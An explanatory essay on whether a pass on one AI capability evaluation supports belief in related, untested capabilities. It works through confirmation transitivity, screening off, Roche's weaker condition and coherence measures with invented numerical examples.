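# Whether evidence of one capability should raise confidence in related capabilities

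## The question, the terms and a worked example

A capability evaluation is a test that developers or outside researchers run on an AI system to find out what it can do. Each evaluation covers a narrow set of tasks, such as repairing bugs in a code library or answering chemistry questions. The people who decide whether to release, buy or restrict a system usually care about tasks outside that set, so they reason from the results they have. If a system has passed a test of capability A and nobody has tested it for capability B, is the pass a reason to think it has B, and how strong a reason?

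Philosophers of science studied this problem before AI researchers did, because scientists often take evidence for one hypothesis as evidence for a related one. Dietrich and Moretti (2005), in *On coherent sets and the transmission of confirmation*, proved that this inference is justified when the two hypotheses fit together closely enough. AI researchers have measured how strongly scores on different benchmarks (standardised test sets) correlate across models. An evaluator needs the theory to identify which probabilities matter and the measurements to estimate them roughly.

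### Why B goes untested

Cost is the most ordinary reason. Tests of AI agents, which use software tools to work through a task over many steps, are expensive because every step uses computing time. Princeton researchers spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs for the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), which covers nine models and nine benchmarks. A single run of a frontier model through GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, can cost $2,829, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). *EarlyEval* (2026) reports costs of several hundred dollars for one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair problems, and more than $2,200 for one pass of the most expensive model over a version that includes images. Each run or pass gives one measurement of one configuration, and a developer may want dozens of measurements.

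Staff time is scarce too. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measuring each model takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks of work. In May 2026, its list of recent models without a measurement included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

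Other capabilities, such as helping to build a chemical weapon, are too dangerous to test directly. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends proxy tests, which are safe tasks that resemble the dangerous one, but cautions that their results do not always predict what happens in real situations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses WMDP-Chem, a multiple-choice test of hazardous chemical knowledge, as a proxy test of the Beam model. It adds that higher accuracy does not by itself demonstrate an operational weapons capability.

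Sometimes no adequate test exists. METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated, meaning the strongest systems solve so much of it that it can hardly distinguish between them. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities listed in the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. They found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. However, they included only six question-and-answer benchmarks and deliberately left out coding tests, so this finding applies to popular exam-style tests, not to every test in use.

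### Credence and confirmation

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who is 80% confident that a system can do a task has a credence of 0.8 that it can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the standard rules for credences. A person divides the possibilities into separate cases and assigns them credences that sum to 1. When evidence rules out some cases, the person sets those credences to zero and multiplies the rest by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. If one remaining case was twice as probable as another before the evidence, it still is afterwards.

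The numbers that come out of this procedure are conditional probabilities. The probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E is the share of the E cases in which H is also true:

P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

Evidence E confirms H when P(H given E) is greater than P(H). Dietrich and Moretti use "confirm" in this sense, in which any rise in probability counts, however slight. In everyday English, the word suggests that the matter is settled, or nearly. Philosophers have repeatedly had to separate the two meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation uses Rudolf Carnap's term "firmness" for the second, the overall credibility of a claim given the evidence.

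The encyclopedia uses the example of a rare disease, and the numbers here are invented. Suppose one person in 1,000 has the disease, and a test comes out positive for 99% of people who have it and 5% of people who don't. Among 100,000 people, 100 are ill and 99 of them test positive, but so do 4,995 healthy people. A positive result therefore raises the probability of disease nineteenfold, from 0.1% to about 1.9%, but the patient is still almost certainly healthy.

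The same arithmetic can apply to claims about dangerous capabilities. If very few systems have a capability, a good result on a related test may greatly raise the probability that a system has it and still leave that probability small. Anyone who reports that a result "supports" such a claim should give the credence before and after, because accurate descriptions of the same change can leave very different impressions. For the patient above, "nineteen times likelier" and "up by less than two percentage points" are both true.

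Confirmation also depends on what a person already knows. The full definition in the encyclopedia compares P(H given E and k) with P(H given k), where k stands for background knowledge. For example, a positive test means less to a doctor who has just seen a better test come back negative. This dependence causes most of the difficulty in inferring one capability from another.

### The score and the capability

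A capability claim states that a given system can do a given kind of task, at a stated level, under stated conditions. These details are easy to leave out, but they affect whether the claim is true. Finding a flaw in software and exploiting it, for example, are separate capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reviewed the public evidence on Anthropic's Mythos models and found a real jump in exploiting flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The level matters as well. METR estimated the time horizon of a GPT-5 agent at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it should succeed half the time on tasks of that length. The agent always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so "it can do two-hour tasks" is too vague to be true or false.

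An evaluation result is only a system's score, but researchers often treat it as the system's capability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) says the field tends to report benchmark results "as if they are synonymous with general model capabilities", so that a model that scores well on a mathematics test is said to have a general ability to reason mathematically.

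A score can change while the model stays the same. Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard website reports a second attempt at the CORE-Bench benchmark with the model Claude Opus 4.5. The team changed the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps) and corrected some grading errors by hand. The score rose so far that they declared the benchmark solved, which showed that the earlier score had reflected a poor scaffold as well as the model.

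Test scores can also overstate a capability. Prandi and colleagues point out that OpenAI included data from two mathematics benchmarks in GPT-4's training, which makes a high score on those benchmarks weaker evidence of reasoning. Developers sometimes qualify their own results for similar reasons. Anthropic tested how well a variant of Claude Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals could run an online influence campaign. The score fell within the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic cautioned that the test looked saturated and the targets were simulated.

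A benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a literature review which found that only 53.4% of benchmark papers offered any evidence that their test measures the intended capability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that safety tests of supposedly the same concept often rank models differently. It is sensible, as *Position* (2025) argues, to treat a score as data from which to infer a capability, and to state the assumptions behind the inference. Inferring capability B from a test of capability A then takes two steps, from the score to A and from A to B, and either can fail.

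### An example with numbers

Let A be the claim that a system can solve hard programming problems, and let B be the claim that it can find serious flaws in unfamiliar software. Let E be the evaluation result that the system passes the programming test.

The example has a real counterpart. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and that the model's skill at them arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Anyone who had seen only its programming scores would have had to decide, as in the example, whether those scores were evidence of skill at security.

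The figures here are invented for illustration. Before the test, an evaluator has these credences about the system:

| | B true | B false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A true** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| **A false** | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| **Total** | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

So P(A) = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, and P(B) = 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40. Of the systems with A, 90% pass the programming test. So do 20% of the systems without A, perhaps because they had seen similar problems in training.

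It helps to picture 100 systems that match the table. Fifty have A, and 45 of those pass. Fifty lack A, and 10 of those pass anyway. In all 55 pass, which gives

P(E) = 0.90 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.55

and 45 of the 55 have A, which gives

P(A given E) = 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82 (rounded)

The pass confirms A, and here it also makes A probable. A failure would have lowered the credence in A to 0.11, because only 5 of the 45 systems that fail have the capability. In general, if passing a test raises the probability of a claim, failing it must lower that probability, so an evaluator who would have read either result as support for A was not testing A.

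The change in credence depends on the ratio of the two pass rates, 90% to 20%, or 4.5 to 1. The evaluator started with even odds on A, so the pass raises the odds to 4.5 to 1. If systems without A passed 60% of the time, the same pass would raise the credence only to 0.60.

The figures so far do not determine what the evaluator should now believe about B. The pass rates compare systems that have A with systems that lack it. They do not show whether, among the 50 systems with A, the 25 that also have B pass more often than the 25 that do not. The same information is missing for the systems without A. Dietrich and Moretti start from a similar problem, in which the reasoner does not know every probability. A reasoner who did could look up P(B given E) directly, without going through A.

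### Misleading links

Two capability claims are linked when learning that one is true would change the credence in the other. A and B are linked in the table. Of the 50 systems with A, 25 have B, so P(B given A) is 0.50, compared with 0.40 for systems in general. The link is modest, since someone certain that the system can program would still think it equally likely to have or lack B.

A misleading link is a correlation across systems that gives no reason to change one's credence about a particular system, given what one already knows about it. The same 100 systems show why the definition needs that last condition. Suppose that 50 of them are large and 50 are small. Among the large systems, 75% have A and 60% have B; among the small ones, 25% have A and 20% have B. Within each group the two capabilities are independent, so a large system with A is no more likely to have B than a large system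 without A. The combined totals for the two groups are exactly those in the table.

Now take two evaluators who both learn that the system has A. The first does not know its size. She is right to raise her credence in B from 0.40 to 0.50, because a system with A is probably large, and large systems more often have B. The second already knew that the system was large, so his credence in B was 0.60. It stays at 0.60, because A does not make B any more likely once the size is known. He would be wrong to raise it because of the correlation between A and B, and also wrong to conclude that B is unlikely. His credence is still higher than hers, because he knows that the system is large.

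Most real evaluators are closer to the second position. They know who built the system, roughly when, and how it did on a range of other tests. A correlation across all models may reflect little beyond such facts. But if skill at programming itself helps a system find flaws, the link would remain even when the evaluator knows the system's size. The four numbers in the table could be the same in both cases.

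## Checking whether support for one claim reaches another

In the worked example, a system passes a programming test (E), and the evaluator's credence that it can solve hard programming problems (A) rises from 0.50 to 0.82. She also believes that systems with A are more likely than others to be able to find serious flaws in unfamiliar software (B). These two facts do not guarantee that the pass is evidence for B, though it would be natural for her to treat it as such. An example with a pack of cards shows why.

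Confirmation is not transitive. Evidence can support one claim, and that claim can support a second, without the evidence supporting the second. Roche's *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support* opens with an example in which someone draws a card at random. Learning that the card is a heart raises the probability that it is red from 1/2 to 1, and learning that it is red raises the probability that it is a diamond from 1/4 to 1/2. But learning that it is a heart lowers the probability that it is a diamond to zero, because hearts are the red cards that are not diamonds. Similarly, some systems with capability A have capability B and some lack it, and a programming test may happen to pick out the ones that lack it.

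Roche and Shogenji's *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore* gives a more everyday example. Learning that someone is an academic philosopher makes it more likely that she has a doctorate, and people with doctorates are more likely than others to be well paid. But it does not follow that academic philosophers are more likely than others to be well paid.

### Hempel's condition and the dispute over indirect support

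In the 1940s the philosopher Carl Hempel proposed the special consequence condition, a rule he thought any theory of confirmation should obey. Under this rule, evidence that confirms a hypothesis also confirms whatever the hypothesis logically implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) adds background knowledge to the formal statement, so the rule also covers what the hypothesis and that knowledge imply together. The rule looks much safer than transitivity in general, because if the first claim is true, the second must be true too.

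Rudolf Carnap showed that the rule fails. Salmon's *Confirmation and Relevance* explains Carnap's diagnosis that Hempel had confused a claim's firmness, or how probable it is given the evidence, with a rise in its probability. The rule holds for firmness, since a claim is never more probable than something it implies, but not for rises in probability. Salmon thought that on this point "our intuitions mislead us most seductively".

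The standard counterexample, which Roche and Shogenji adapt from Fred Dretske, involves a zoo visitor who sees an animal that looks like a zebra. If it is a zebra, then it is not a mule painted to look like one. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that of the zoo's 1,000 animals, 100 are zebras, one is a painted mule and 899 look nothing like zebras. Of the 101 animals that look like zebras, 100 are zebras. The animal's appearance therefore raises the probability that it is a zebra from 0.10 to 0.99, but lowers the probability that it is not a painted mule from 0.999 to 0.990. The second claim remains very probable even though the evidence counts against it.

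Evidence can raise confidence in a strong capability claim while lowering confidence in a weaker claim that it implies. Suppose an evaluator has a credence of 0.2 that a system succeeds at a task at least 80% of the time, and 0.7 that it succeeds at least half the time. She then learns that the system does the same thing on every run, so it must either always succeed or always fail. Both claims are now true only if it always succeeds. If she gives that a probability of 0.4, her credence in the stronger claim rises from 0.2 to 0.4, while her credence in the weaker one falls from 0.7 to 0.4.

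In a 1991 paper on rival scientific theories, Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued that evidence can indirectly support a theory that does not predict it. They were replying to philosophers who held that no evidence could favour one of two theories that make the same observable predictions. Their main example, drawn as a diagram in the University of Pittsburgh seminar handout *Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin* (2020), is continental drift, which implies both that climates have varied and that the magnetic alignment of rocks has changed. Old magnetism preserved in rocks supports the claim about alignment. It therefore supports continental drift, which in turn supports the claim about climate. Laudan and Leplin also argued that a true prediction may give no support. The hypothesis that reading scripture brings on puberty correctly predicts that boys who read it for years will reach puberty,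 but boys who don't read it will too.

Samir Okasha objected in 1997 that if "related" means only that one claim logically implies another, the geological argument would let any evidence support any claim. Dietrich and Moretti accept this objection. The argument moves from a claim to a theory that implies it, then from that theory to something else it implies. Suppose both steps were always valid, and that passing a programming test supports the claim that a system has capability A. The result would also support the claim "the system has A and can predict earthquakes", because that claim implies that the system has A. It would then support the claim that the system can predict earthquakes, because the combined claim implies that too.

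People reason the same way when they treat a good coding score as evidence of general intelligence, and then treat general intelligence as a reason to expect skill at biology. The conclusion may be right, but it needs more support than the fact that general intelligence would include both skills. Dietrich and Moretti's requirement that the two claims fit together closely is one way to provide that support. Acuña and Dieks (2013), in *Another Look at Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination of Theory Choice*, judged the geological reasoning essentially correct, but thought it showed only that scientists may eventually find evidence to separate two such theories.

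### When the capability screens off the test result

In the card example, support for "red" doesn't reach "diamond" because a heart bears on "diamond" directly, as well as through "red". An evaluator therefore wants to know whether the test result, E, bears on B only through A. If it does, A screens off E from B, meaning that once she knows whether A is true, learning E would not change her credence in B. Stating this condition takes two equations, one for A being true and one for A being false.

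P(B given A and E) = P(B given A)

P(B given not-A and E) = P(B given not-A)

The first equation means that, among systems with A, those that pass the programming test have B exactly as often as those that fail it. The second means the same for systems without A.

Tomoji Shogenji proved in *A Condition for Transitivity in Probabilistic Support* (2003) that confirmation is transitive under this condition. Dietrich and Moretti state a stronger form of the result. If E confirms A, and A screens off E from B, then E confirms B exactly when A and B are positively dependent, meaning that P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B). In the example, P(A and B) is 0.25 and the product is 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20, so E confirms B. In *Screening off generalized* (2021), Atkinson and Peijnenburg credit Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober with an earlier proof, for probabilistic causes, in 1983, and conjecture that Hans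 Reichenbach may have known the result before them.

Shogenji had testimony in mind. Suppose a reliable witness reports that a card is red. The report doesn't help someone who already knows whether the card is red to guess whether it is a heart. A capability test resembles a witness to A, and screening off is plausible where the capability affects the test result and is separately connected with B. Dietrich and Moretti find screening off a less natural assumption when the claims are scientific laws or axioms, because the usual reason for assuming it relies on causes and effects between events.

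Even with testimony there are exceptions, and Shogenji gives one. Suppose that living in India makes someone more likely to speak Hindi, and the Dalai Lama says in Hindi that he lives in India. His statement is evidence that he speaks Hindi even for a listener who already knew where he lived. Similarly, if some problems in a programming test involve repairing security flaws, a system that passes has also shown a little of B.

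### How much of the support arrives

Screening off also fixes the size of the change in B. After the pass, the credence in B is an average over the two possibilities for A:

P(B given E) = P(B given A and E) × P(A given E) + P(B given not-A and E) × P(not-A given E)

Under screening off, E makes no difference to B once A is settled, so the formula simplifies:

P(B given E) = P(B given A) × P(A given E) + P(B given not-A) × [1 − P(A given E)]

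Before the pass, the same average was

P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) + P(B given not-A) × [1 − P(A)]

Subtracting the third line from the second leaves

P(B given E) − P(B) = [P(B given A) − P(B given not-A)] × [P(A given E) − P(A)]

The first bracket is the strength of the link between the capabilities, and the second is how much the result changed the credence in A. In the example, 50% of the systems with A have B, compared with 0.15 / 0.50 = 30% of the systems without A, so the strength of the link is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. The pass raised the credence in A by 0.318, so the credence in B rises by 0.20 × 0.318 = 0.064, from 0.40 to 0.46.

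Counting the systems gives the same answer. Of 1,000 systems, 450 pass and have A, and half of those, 225, have B. Another 100 pass without A, and 30 of those have B. So 255 of the 550 that pass, or 46%, have B.

Under the formula, programming tests can raise the evaluator's credence in B to at most 0.50, because even a system that certainly has A has only an even chance of having B. Passing more tests would bring her credence closer to that limit. A failed test would lower it to 0.32.

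When both brackets are negative, their product is positive, so evidence against A raises the credence in B. For example, if training for A crowds out B, so that systems with A have B less often, then a system's failure on the test for A raises the credence that it has B. *Transitivity and partial screening off* makes the general point that disconfirmation is not transitive under the condition that makes confirmation transitive.

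Screening off guarantees that the probability of B rises, but as Roche and Shogenji point out in their paper on Moore, it does not guarantee that B will reach the threshold a person requires for accepting a claim. Suppose that an evaluator accepts claims at 0.80, and that the link is much stronger than in the example, with B present in 85% of systems that have A and 10% of those that lack it. The pass raises the probability of A to 0.82, above her threshold. If she were certain of A, the probability of B would be 0.85, also above her threshold. But the pass raises the probability of B only from 0.475 to 0.71. She can therefore accept that the system has A and that a system with A has B, yet still lack sufficient grounds for accepting that the system has B.

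### Longer chains

Evaluators often want to draw conclusions about claims beyond B. Let C be the claim that the system can break into a well-defended company network on its own. Suppose that C is true of 30% of systems for which B is true and 10% of systems for which B is false, and that the test result gives no further evidence about C once we know whether B is true. The initial credence in C is then 0.18. The strength of this second link is the difference between the two rates, 0.20, so the rise of 0.064 in credence in B raises credence in C by 0.013, from 0.18 to 0.19, which means the programming test provides almost no evidence about network intrusion.

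Much stronger links lose support too. If every link had a strength of 0.80, three of them would roughly halve the original change.

In *Dwindling Confirmation*, Roche and Shogenji proved that this shrinkage does not depend on measuring support by subtraction. On all thirteen measures of confirmation they list from the literature, support falls at each step of a chain under screening off, provided that no item in the chain logically implies the next or follows from it. One easily interpreted measure is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes, which is the rise in probability divided by one minus the starting probability. These shares multiply along the chain. The pass removes 64% of the doubt about A, 11% of the doubt about B and less than 2% of the doubt about C.

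Ratios are a worse guide to whether support for one claim reaches another. Roche and Shogenji describe cases in which the evidence multiplies the probability of the first claim by about 100,000, and the first claim does the same for the second, but the evidence multiplies the probability of the second claim by only about 1.01. People tend to quote ratios for rare capabilities, but even when both ratios are large, the evidence may give almost no support to the second claim.

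Without screening off, support can even grow from one claim to the next. Suppose we learn that a card is either a face card or the ace of hearts. This raises the probability that it is a heart only from 1/4 to 4/13. If the card is a heart, it is slightly more likely to be a king, a queen or the ace of hearts. But what we learned raises the probability of this second claim from 9/52 to 9/13, because it bears on the claim directly.

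### A test that favours narrowly trained systems

Direct effects can also work in the opposite direction. Suppose that the programming test consists of competition puzzles, and that some developers train their systems on little else. Those systems always pass if they have A, and some pass without it because they have learned the format. Systems with B, which have had more varied training, always fail without A and sometimes fail even with it, perhaps because the automatic checker rejects their style of code.

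The table compares this test with the earlier one, again for 1,000 systems and with invented numbers.

| | All systems | Pass, with screening off | Pass, on the puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A and B** | 250 | 225 | 200 |
| **A only** | 250 | 225 | 250 |
| **B only** | 150 | 30 | 0 |
| **Neither** | 350 | 70 | 100 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 550 | 550 |
| **Share with B** | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.36 |

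On either test, 90% of the systems with A pass and 20% of the systems without it do, so a pass on either raises the credence in A to 0.82. The link between A and B is also the same, since the first column has not changed. An evaluator who knew only how A relates to the test and to B could not tell the two tests apart. Yet a pass on the puzzle test lowers the credence in B from 0.40 to 0.36.

The change in B now has three parts. The support through A is still 0.064. Among systems with A, passing lowers the share with B from 0.50 to 0.44, which subtracts 0.045 because 82% of passing systems have A. Among systems without A, who make up the other 18%, passing lowers the share with B from 0.30 to zero, which subtracts another 0.055. Overall, B falls by 0.036.

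This is the worst case those figures allow. At least 200 of the 450 passing systems with A must have B, because only 250 systems have A without B. In the best case, all 250 systems with both capabilities would pass, along with 100 of the systems with B only. The credence in B after a pass could therefore be anything from 0.36 to 0.64.

A more accurate test of A narrows that range. If 98% of the systems with A passed and only 2% of those without it did, the credence in B would have to lie between 0.48 and 0.52, regardless of the test's other properties. An evaluator who doubts that screening off holds can therefore look for a better test of A, which requires no knowledge of B.

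### Roche's weaker condition

Exact screening off is a demanding condition, and Roche showed in 2012 that a weaker one is enough. Each equals sign in the two equations can be replaced with "greater than or equal to". Then, if E confirms A, A confirms B, and E never counts against B once we know whether A is true, E confirms B. The proof uses the same sum, because any direct effects of E on B can only add to the support E gives B through A.

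The first test satisfies Roche's condition because both sides are equal. The puzzle test violates both halves of the condition because 0.44 is less than 0.50 and 0 is less than 0.30.

Many real departures from screening off are harmless. In Roche's example, a reliable daughter reports that the neighbour has bought a Ferrari. Even if she is wrong, the car is probably a sports car, because people seldom mistake a family saloon for a Ferrari. Capability tests often work like this. A system that passes without quite reaching the level A specifies has probably come close, and coming close may also make B more likely.

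The earlier example of large and small systems, where size accounted for the whole link between A and B, gives another case. Suppose that the evaluator does not know a system's size, that every system passing without A is large, and that the result carries no other information about B. A pass is then also evidence that the system is large. Of the 100 systems that pass without A, 60 have B instead of 30, and the credence in B rises to 0.52, above the ceiling of 0.50 that holds only under screening off. Roche and Shogenji's guarantee that support shrinks along a chain also fails under the weaker condition, because the evidence may support the later claim more strongly than the earlier one.

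Roche's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a test that violates it may still support B. If the passing systems numbered 220, 230, 20 and 80 in the table's four groups, passing would count slightly against B both among systems with A and among systems without it. The credence in B would still rise, to 0.44, because these direct effects are too small to cancel the support through A.

Roche and Shogenji recommend the weaker condition over its rivals partly because it is easier to check. One rival requires the credence in A after the evidence to exceed the credence in B before it. Meeting that requirement guarantees support for B only when A logically implies B. In the example, 0.82 exceeds 0.40 on both tests, yet the credence in B falls on the puzzle test. Checking the rival condition also requires two numerical estimates, while checking the weaker condition requires only a judgement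 of direction, which somebody who knows how the test works can often make without numbers.

### What to ask at this step

An assessor who wants to carry support from A to B can begin with these questions.

1. Do systems with A have B more often than systems without it? If the assessor has no grounds for an answer, the pass gives no support for B by this route.
2. Take two systems that both have A, one that passed and one that failed. Is the one that passed less likely to have B? The same question applies to two systems that both lack A. Two confident answers of "no" satisfy Roche's condition, and a "yes" to either calls for an estimate of how large the effect is.
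3. How did the developer get the pass? A programming score from a model drilled on puzzles is weaker evidence of security skill than the same score from a broadly trained model such as Mythos Preview, and it might be evidence against that skill.
4. Does the test exercise B itself? If it does, the formula probably understates the support, and the parts of the test that involve B deserve a separate score.
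5. How sharply does the test separate systems with A from systems without it? With pass rates of 90% and 20%, the answer to the second question can decide whether B rises or falls. With 98% and 2%, it hardly matters.
6. How many links lie between the test and the claim that matters for the decision? Each one needs its own answers to the first two questions, and the strengths multiply only if screening off holds at every step.

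## How coherent two claims must be for support to pass between them

To apply screening off or Roche's weaker condition, an evaluator has to know how systems with B perform on the test, and often she doesn't. Dietrich and Moretti offer a guarantee that doesn't require this knowledge. It relies on coherence, the degree to which claims fit together. If A and B are coherent enough, any evidence that confirms A also confirms B. How coherent they must be depends on the evidence and on how one measures coherence.

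A coherence measure is a formula that turns the probabilities of a set of claims into a single number. Philosophers have proposed many, partly because they mean different things by coherence. In *Probabilistic Measures of Coherence*, Meijs distinguishes two ways claims can cohere. They can make each other more probable, or they can overlap, meaning that they tend to be true in the same cases. He argues that different measures suit different purposes. Overlap matters more for passing support from one claim to another.

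### Three coherence measures

Tomoji Shogenji proposed the simplest measure of mutual support in 1999. It compares how often the claims are true together with how often they would be if they were independent. For two claims:

Shogenji's measure = P(A and B) / [P(A) × P(B)]

Independent claims have a score of 1. In the running example of programming (A) and finding software flaws (B), the score is 0.25 / 0.20 = 1.25, so learning that a system has A multiplies the probability of B by 1.25.

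Two claims that are true in exactly the same cases ought to cohere perfectly, but the score this measure gives them depends on how probable they are. If each has a probability of 0.5, they score 2. Two claims with probabilities of 0.1 score 5 even if each is true in only half the cases where the other is. *Why Coherence Matters* (Hartmann and Trpin, 2023) describes another problem, which affects larger sets. Three claims can support one another in pairs and still get the neutral score of 1, because the formula measures only how all three fit together.

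Erik Olsson's measure, from 2002, captures overlap:

Olsson's measure = P(A and B) / P(A or B)

This score is the share of systems with at least one of the two capabilities that have both. In the example, it is 0.25 / 0.65 = 0.38. It ranges from 0, when the two claims cannot both be true, to 1, when each is true whenever the other is.

Adding a claim to a set can never raise its coherence score on Olsson's measure, which is sometimes absurd. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" fit together poorly, and adding "Tweety is a penguin" ought to make the set more coherent. The measure can also score two claims that make each other less likely above two that make each other more likely. In an example from Hartmann and Trpin, a man will very probably attend a party, and a woman who avoids him will attend with probability 0.9 if he stays away and 0.6 if he goes. The claims that he attends and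 that she attends score 0.55. At another party, both are unlikely to attend, but she likes his company, so his going raises her probability of attending from 0.1 to 0.5. That pair of claims scores only 0.26. Hartmann and Trpin conclude that no acceptable measure of coherence can behave like this.

Branden Fitelson's measure, published in 2003 and revised in 2004, is an average of how strongly each part of a set supports each other part. It uses this formula for the support A gives to B:

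F(A, B) = [P(B given A) − P(B given not-A)] / [P(B given A) + P(B given not-A)]

For a pair, Fitelson's score is the average of F(A, B) and F(B, A), the support each claim gives the other. In the example, the support from A to B is (0.50 − 0.30) / 0.80 = 0.25 and the support from B to A is 0.20, so the score is 0.225. Independent claims score 0 and equivalent claims score 1. The drawback is that a logically inconsistent set can score higher than a consistent one.

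### Three kinds of transmission

Suppose that E confirms A. Dietrich and Moretti ask whether a measure has a coherence threshold, a score short of the maximum that guarantees that the support spreads. They define three properties that a measure may have:

- Confirmation transmission: if a set contains A and scores at or above the threshold, E confirms every member of the set.
- Confirmation transmission to the conjunction: under the same condition, E confirms the claim that all the members are true together.
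- Weak confirmation transmission: E confirms the other member whenever the set is a pair that contains A and scores at or above the threshold.

The conjunction needs a property of its own because evidence can confirm each claim in a set while refuting their conjunction. In one of their examples, a physicist watches two sources that usually emit nothing but occasionally emit an electron or a positron. She detects the two photons that appear when an electron and a positron destroy each other. This raises the probability that the first source emitted an electron and the probability that the second did, but it rules out that both did.

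The table gives the results, along with the scores and thresholds for the programming test. 90% of systems with A pass this test, compared with 20% of systems without A.

| | Shogenji | Olsson | Fitelson |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Transmission to every member** | no | yes | no |
| **Transmission to the conjunction** | no | yes | no |
| **Transmission within pairs** | no | yes | yes |
| **Score of A and B in the example** | 1.25 | 0.38 | 0.225 |
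| **Threshold in the example** | none exists | 0.74 | 0.85 |

### Why overlap is enough

For Olsson's measure the threshold is

1 / [1 + P(E given A) − P(E)]

The proof has two steps. Let K be the claim that exactly one of A and B is true, so that P(K) says how often the two come apart. Turning Olsson's formula upside down gives

P(A or B) / P(A and B) = 1 + P(K) / P(A and B)

The right-hand side is at least 1 + P(K) / P(A), because A and B cannot both be true more often than A is. If the score reaches the threshold, the left-hand side is at most 1 + P(E given A) − P(E). Combining the two and multiplying by P(A) leaves

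P(K) ≤ P(A and E) − P(A) × P(E)

The right-hand side is the amount by which A and E occur together more often than they would by chance. In the running example it is 0.45 − 0.275 = 0.175.

The remaining step shows that A and B come apart too rarely to cancel this excess. (The algebra here is slightly rearranged from the paper's.) Write "A only" for systems with A but not B, and "B only" for the reverse. In the worst case for B, every A-only system passes and every B-only system fails. Even then P(B and E) is at least P(A and E) − P(A only), while P(B) equals P(A) − P(A only) + P(B only). E confirms B if P(B and E) exceeds P(B) × P(E), and substituting these values shows that it must do so whenever

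P(A and E) − P(A) × P(E) > P(A only) × [1 − P(E)] + P(B only) × P(E)

The right-hand side includes only a fraction of the probability of each kind of disagreement, so it is smaller than P(K), the sum of the two probabilities. The first step showed that P(K) is no larger than the left-hand side, so E confirms B. If A and B always have the same truth value, the right-hand side is zero and the result follows immediately.

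The argument for pairs extends to larger sets with little change. Any two members of a set overlap at least as much as the whole set does, so the argument covers every member. Adding the conjunction of all the members doesn't change the set's score on Olsson's measure, because the conjunction is true exactly when they all are. E therefore confirms the conjunction too, as one more member of the set.

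The card example from the previous section shows that Shogenji's measure has no threshold above which support must pass between two claims. "Red" and "diamond" score 0.25 / (0.5 × 0.25) = 2, which is the highest score any claim can have with "red", including "red" itself. "Diamond" would therefore meet any threshold below the maximum, yet the evidence "heart" confirms "red" and rules out "diamond". The Dietrich and Moretti proof is a general version of this case. On Shogenji's measure, any claim that implies A gets the top score with A, even if it is true in only a small fraction of the cases in which A is true. For example, "the system can program and can predict earthquakes" would get the top score with "the system can program". The measure is useful only when screening off holds, and then any score above 1 is enough for support to pass.

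Fitelson's measure handles this pair correctly, since "red" and "diamond" score 0.75, below the threshold of 0.89 for the evidence "heart". It fails for larger sets because repetition inflates the score. If the set states "red" and "diamond" twice each, in different words, it scores 0.85. If it states them four times each, it scores 0.92, above the threshold for pairs, although "heart" still rules out "diamond". Further repetition can bring the score arbitrarily close to 1. Dietrich and Moretti conjecture that varying the threshold with the number of claims would fix this. A list of capability claims can easily contain near-duplicates, so anyone scoring one with Fitelson's measure should merge them first.

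### The thresholds in use

Fitelson's threshold for pairs is

1 / [1 + P(A and E) − P(A) × P(E)]

This threshold is always higher than Olsson's for the same evidence, because it multiplies the difference P(E given A) − P(E) by P(A). Both thresholds approach 1 as the evidence for A weakens, so weak evidence for A supports only claims almost equivalent to A.

Dietrich and Moretti illustrate the thresholds with Laudan and Leplin's case of continental drift. The evidence is the stripes of alternating magnetic polarity that geologists found on the ocean floor in the 1960s, which recorded the sea floor spreading. They suppose that the stripes had a probability of 0.9 if the continents drift and 0.3 overall, and that drift itself had a prior probability of 0.2. Olsson's threshold is then 1 / (1 + 0.9 − 0.3) = 0.625. If drift and the hypothesis that continental climates have varied are at least that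 coherent on Olsson's measure, the stripes confirm the climate hypothesis as well. The paper gives Fitelson's threshold as 0.833, but the correct value is 1 / (1 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.893.

The paper doesn't calculate how coherent the two hypotheses were. If drift implies that climates have varied, both hypotheses are true whenever drift is, so Olsson's score is 0.2 divided by the probability of the climate hypothesis. The score reaches 0.625 only if that probability was 0.32 or less. The paper calls the climate hypothesis plausible but little confirmed at the time. A geologist who gave it a probability of 0.5 would have got a score of 0.4, too low for the theorem to apply.

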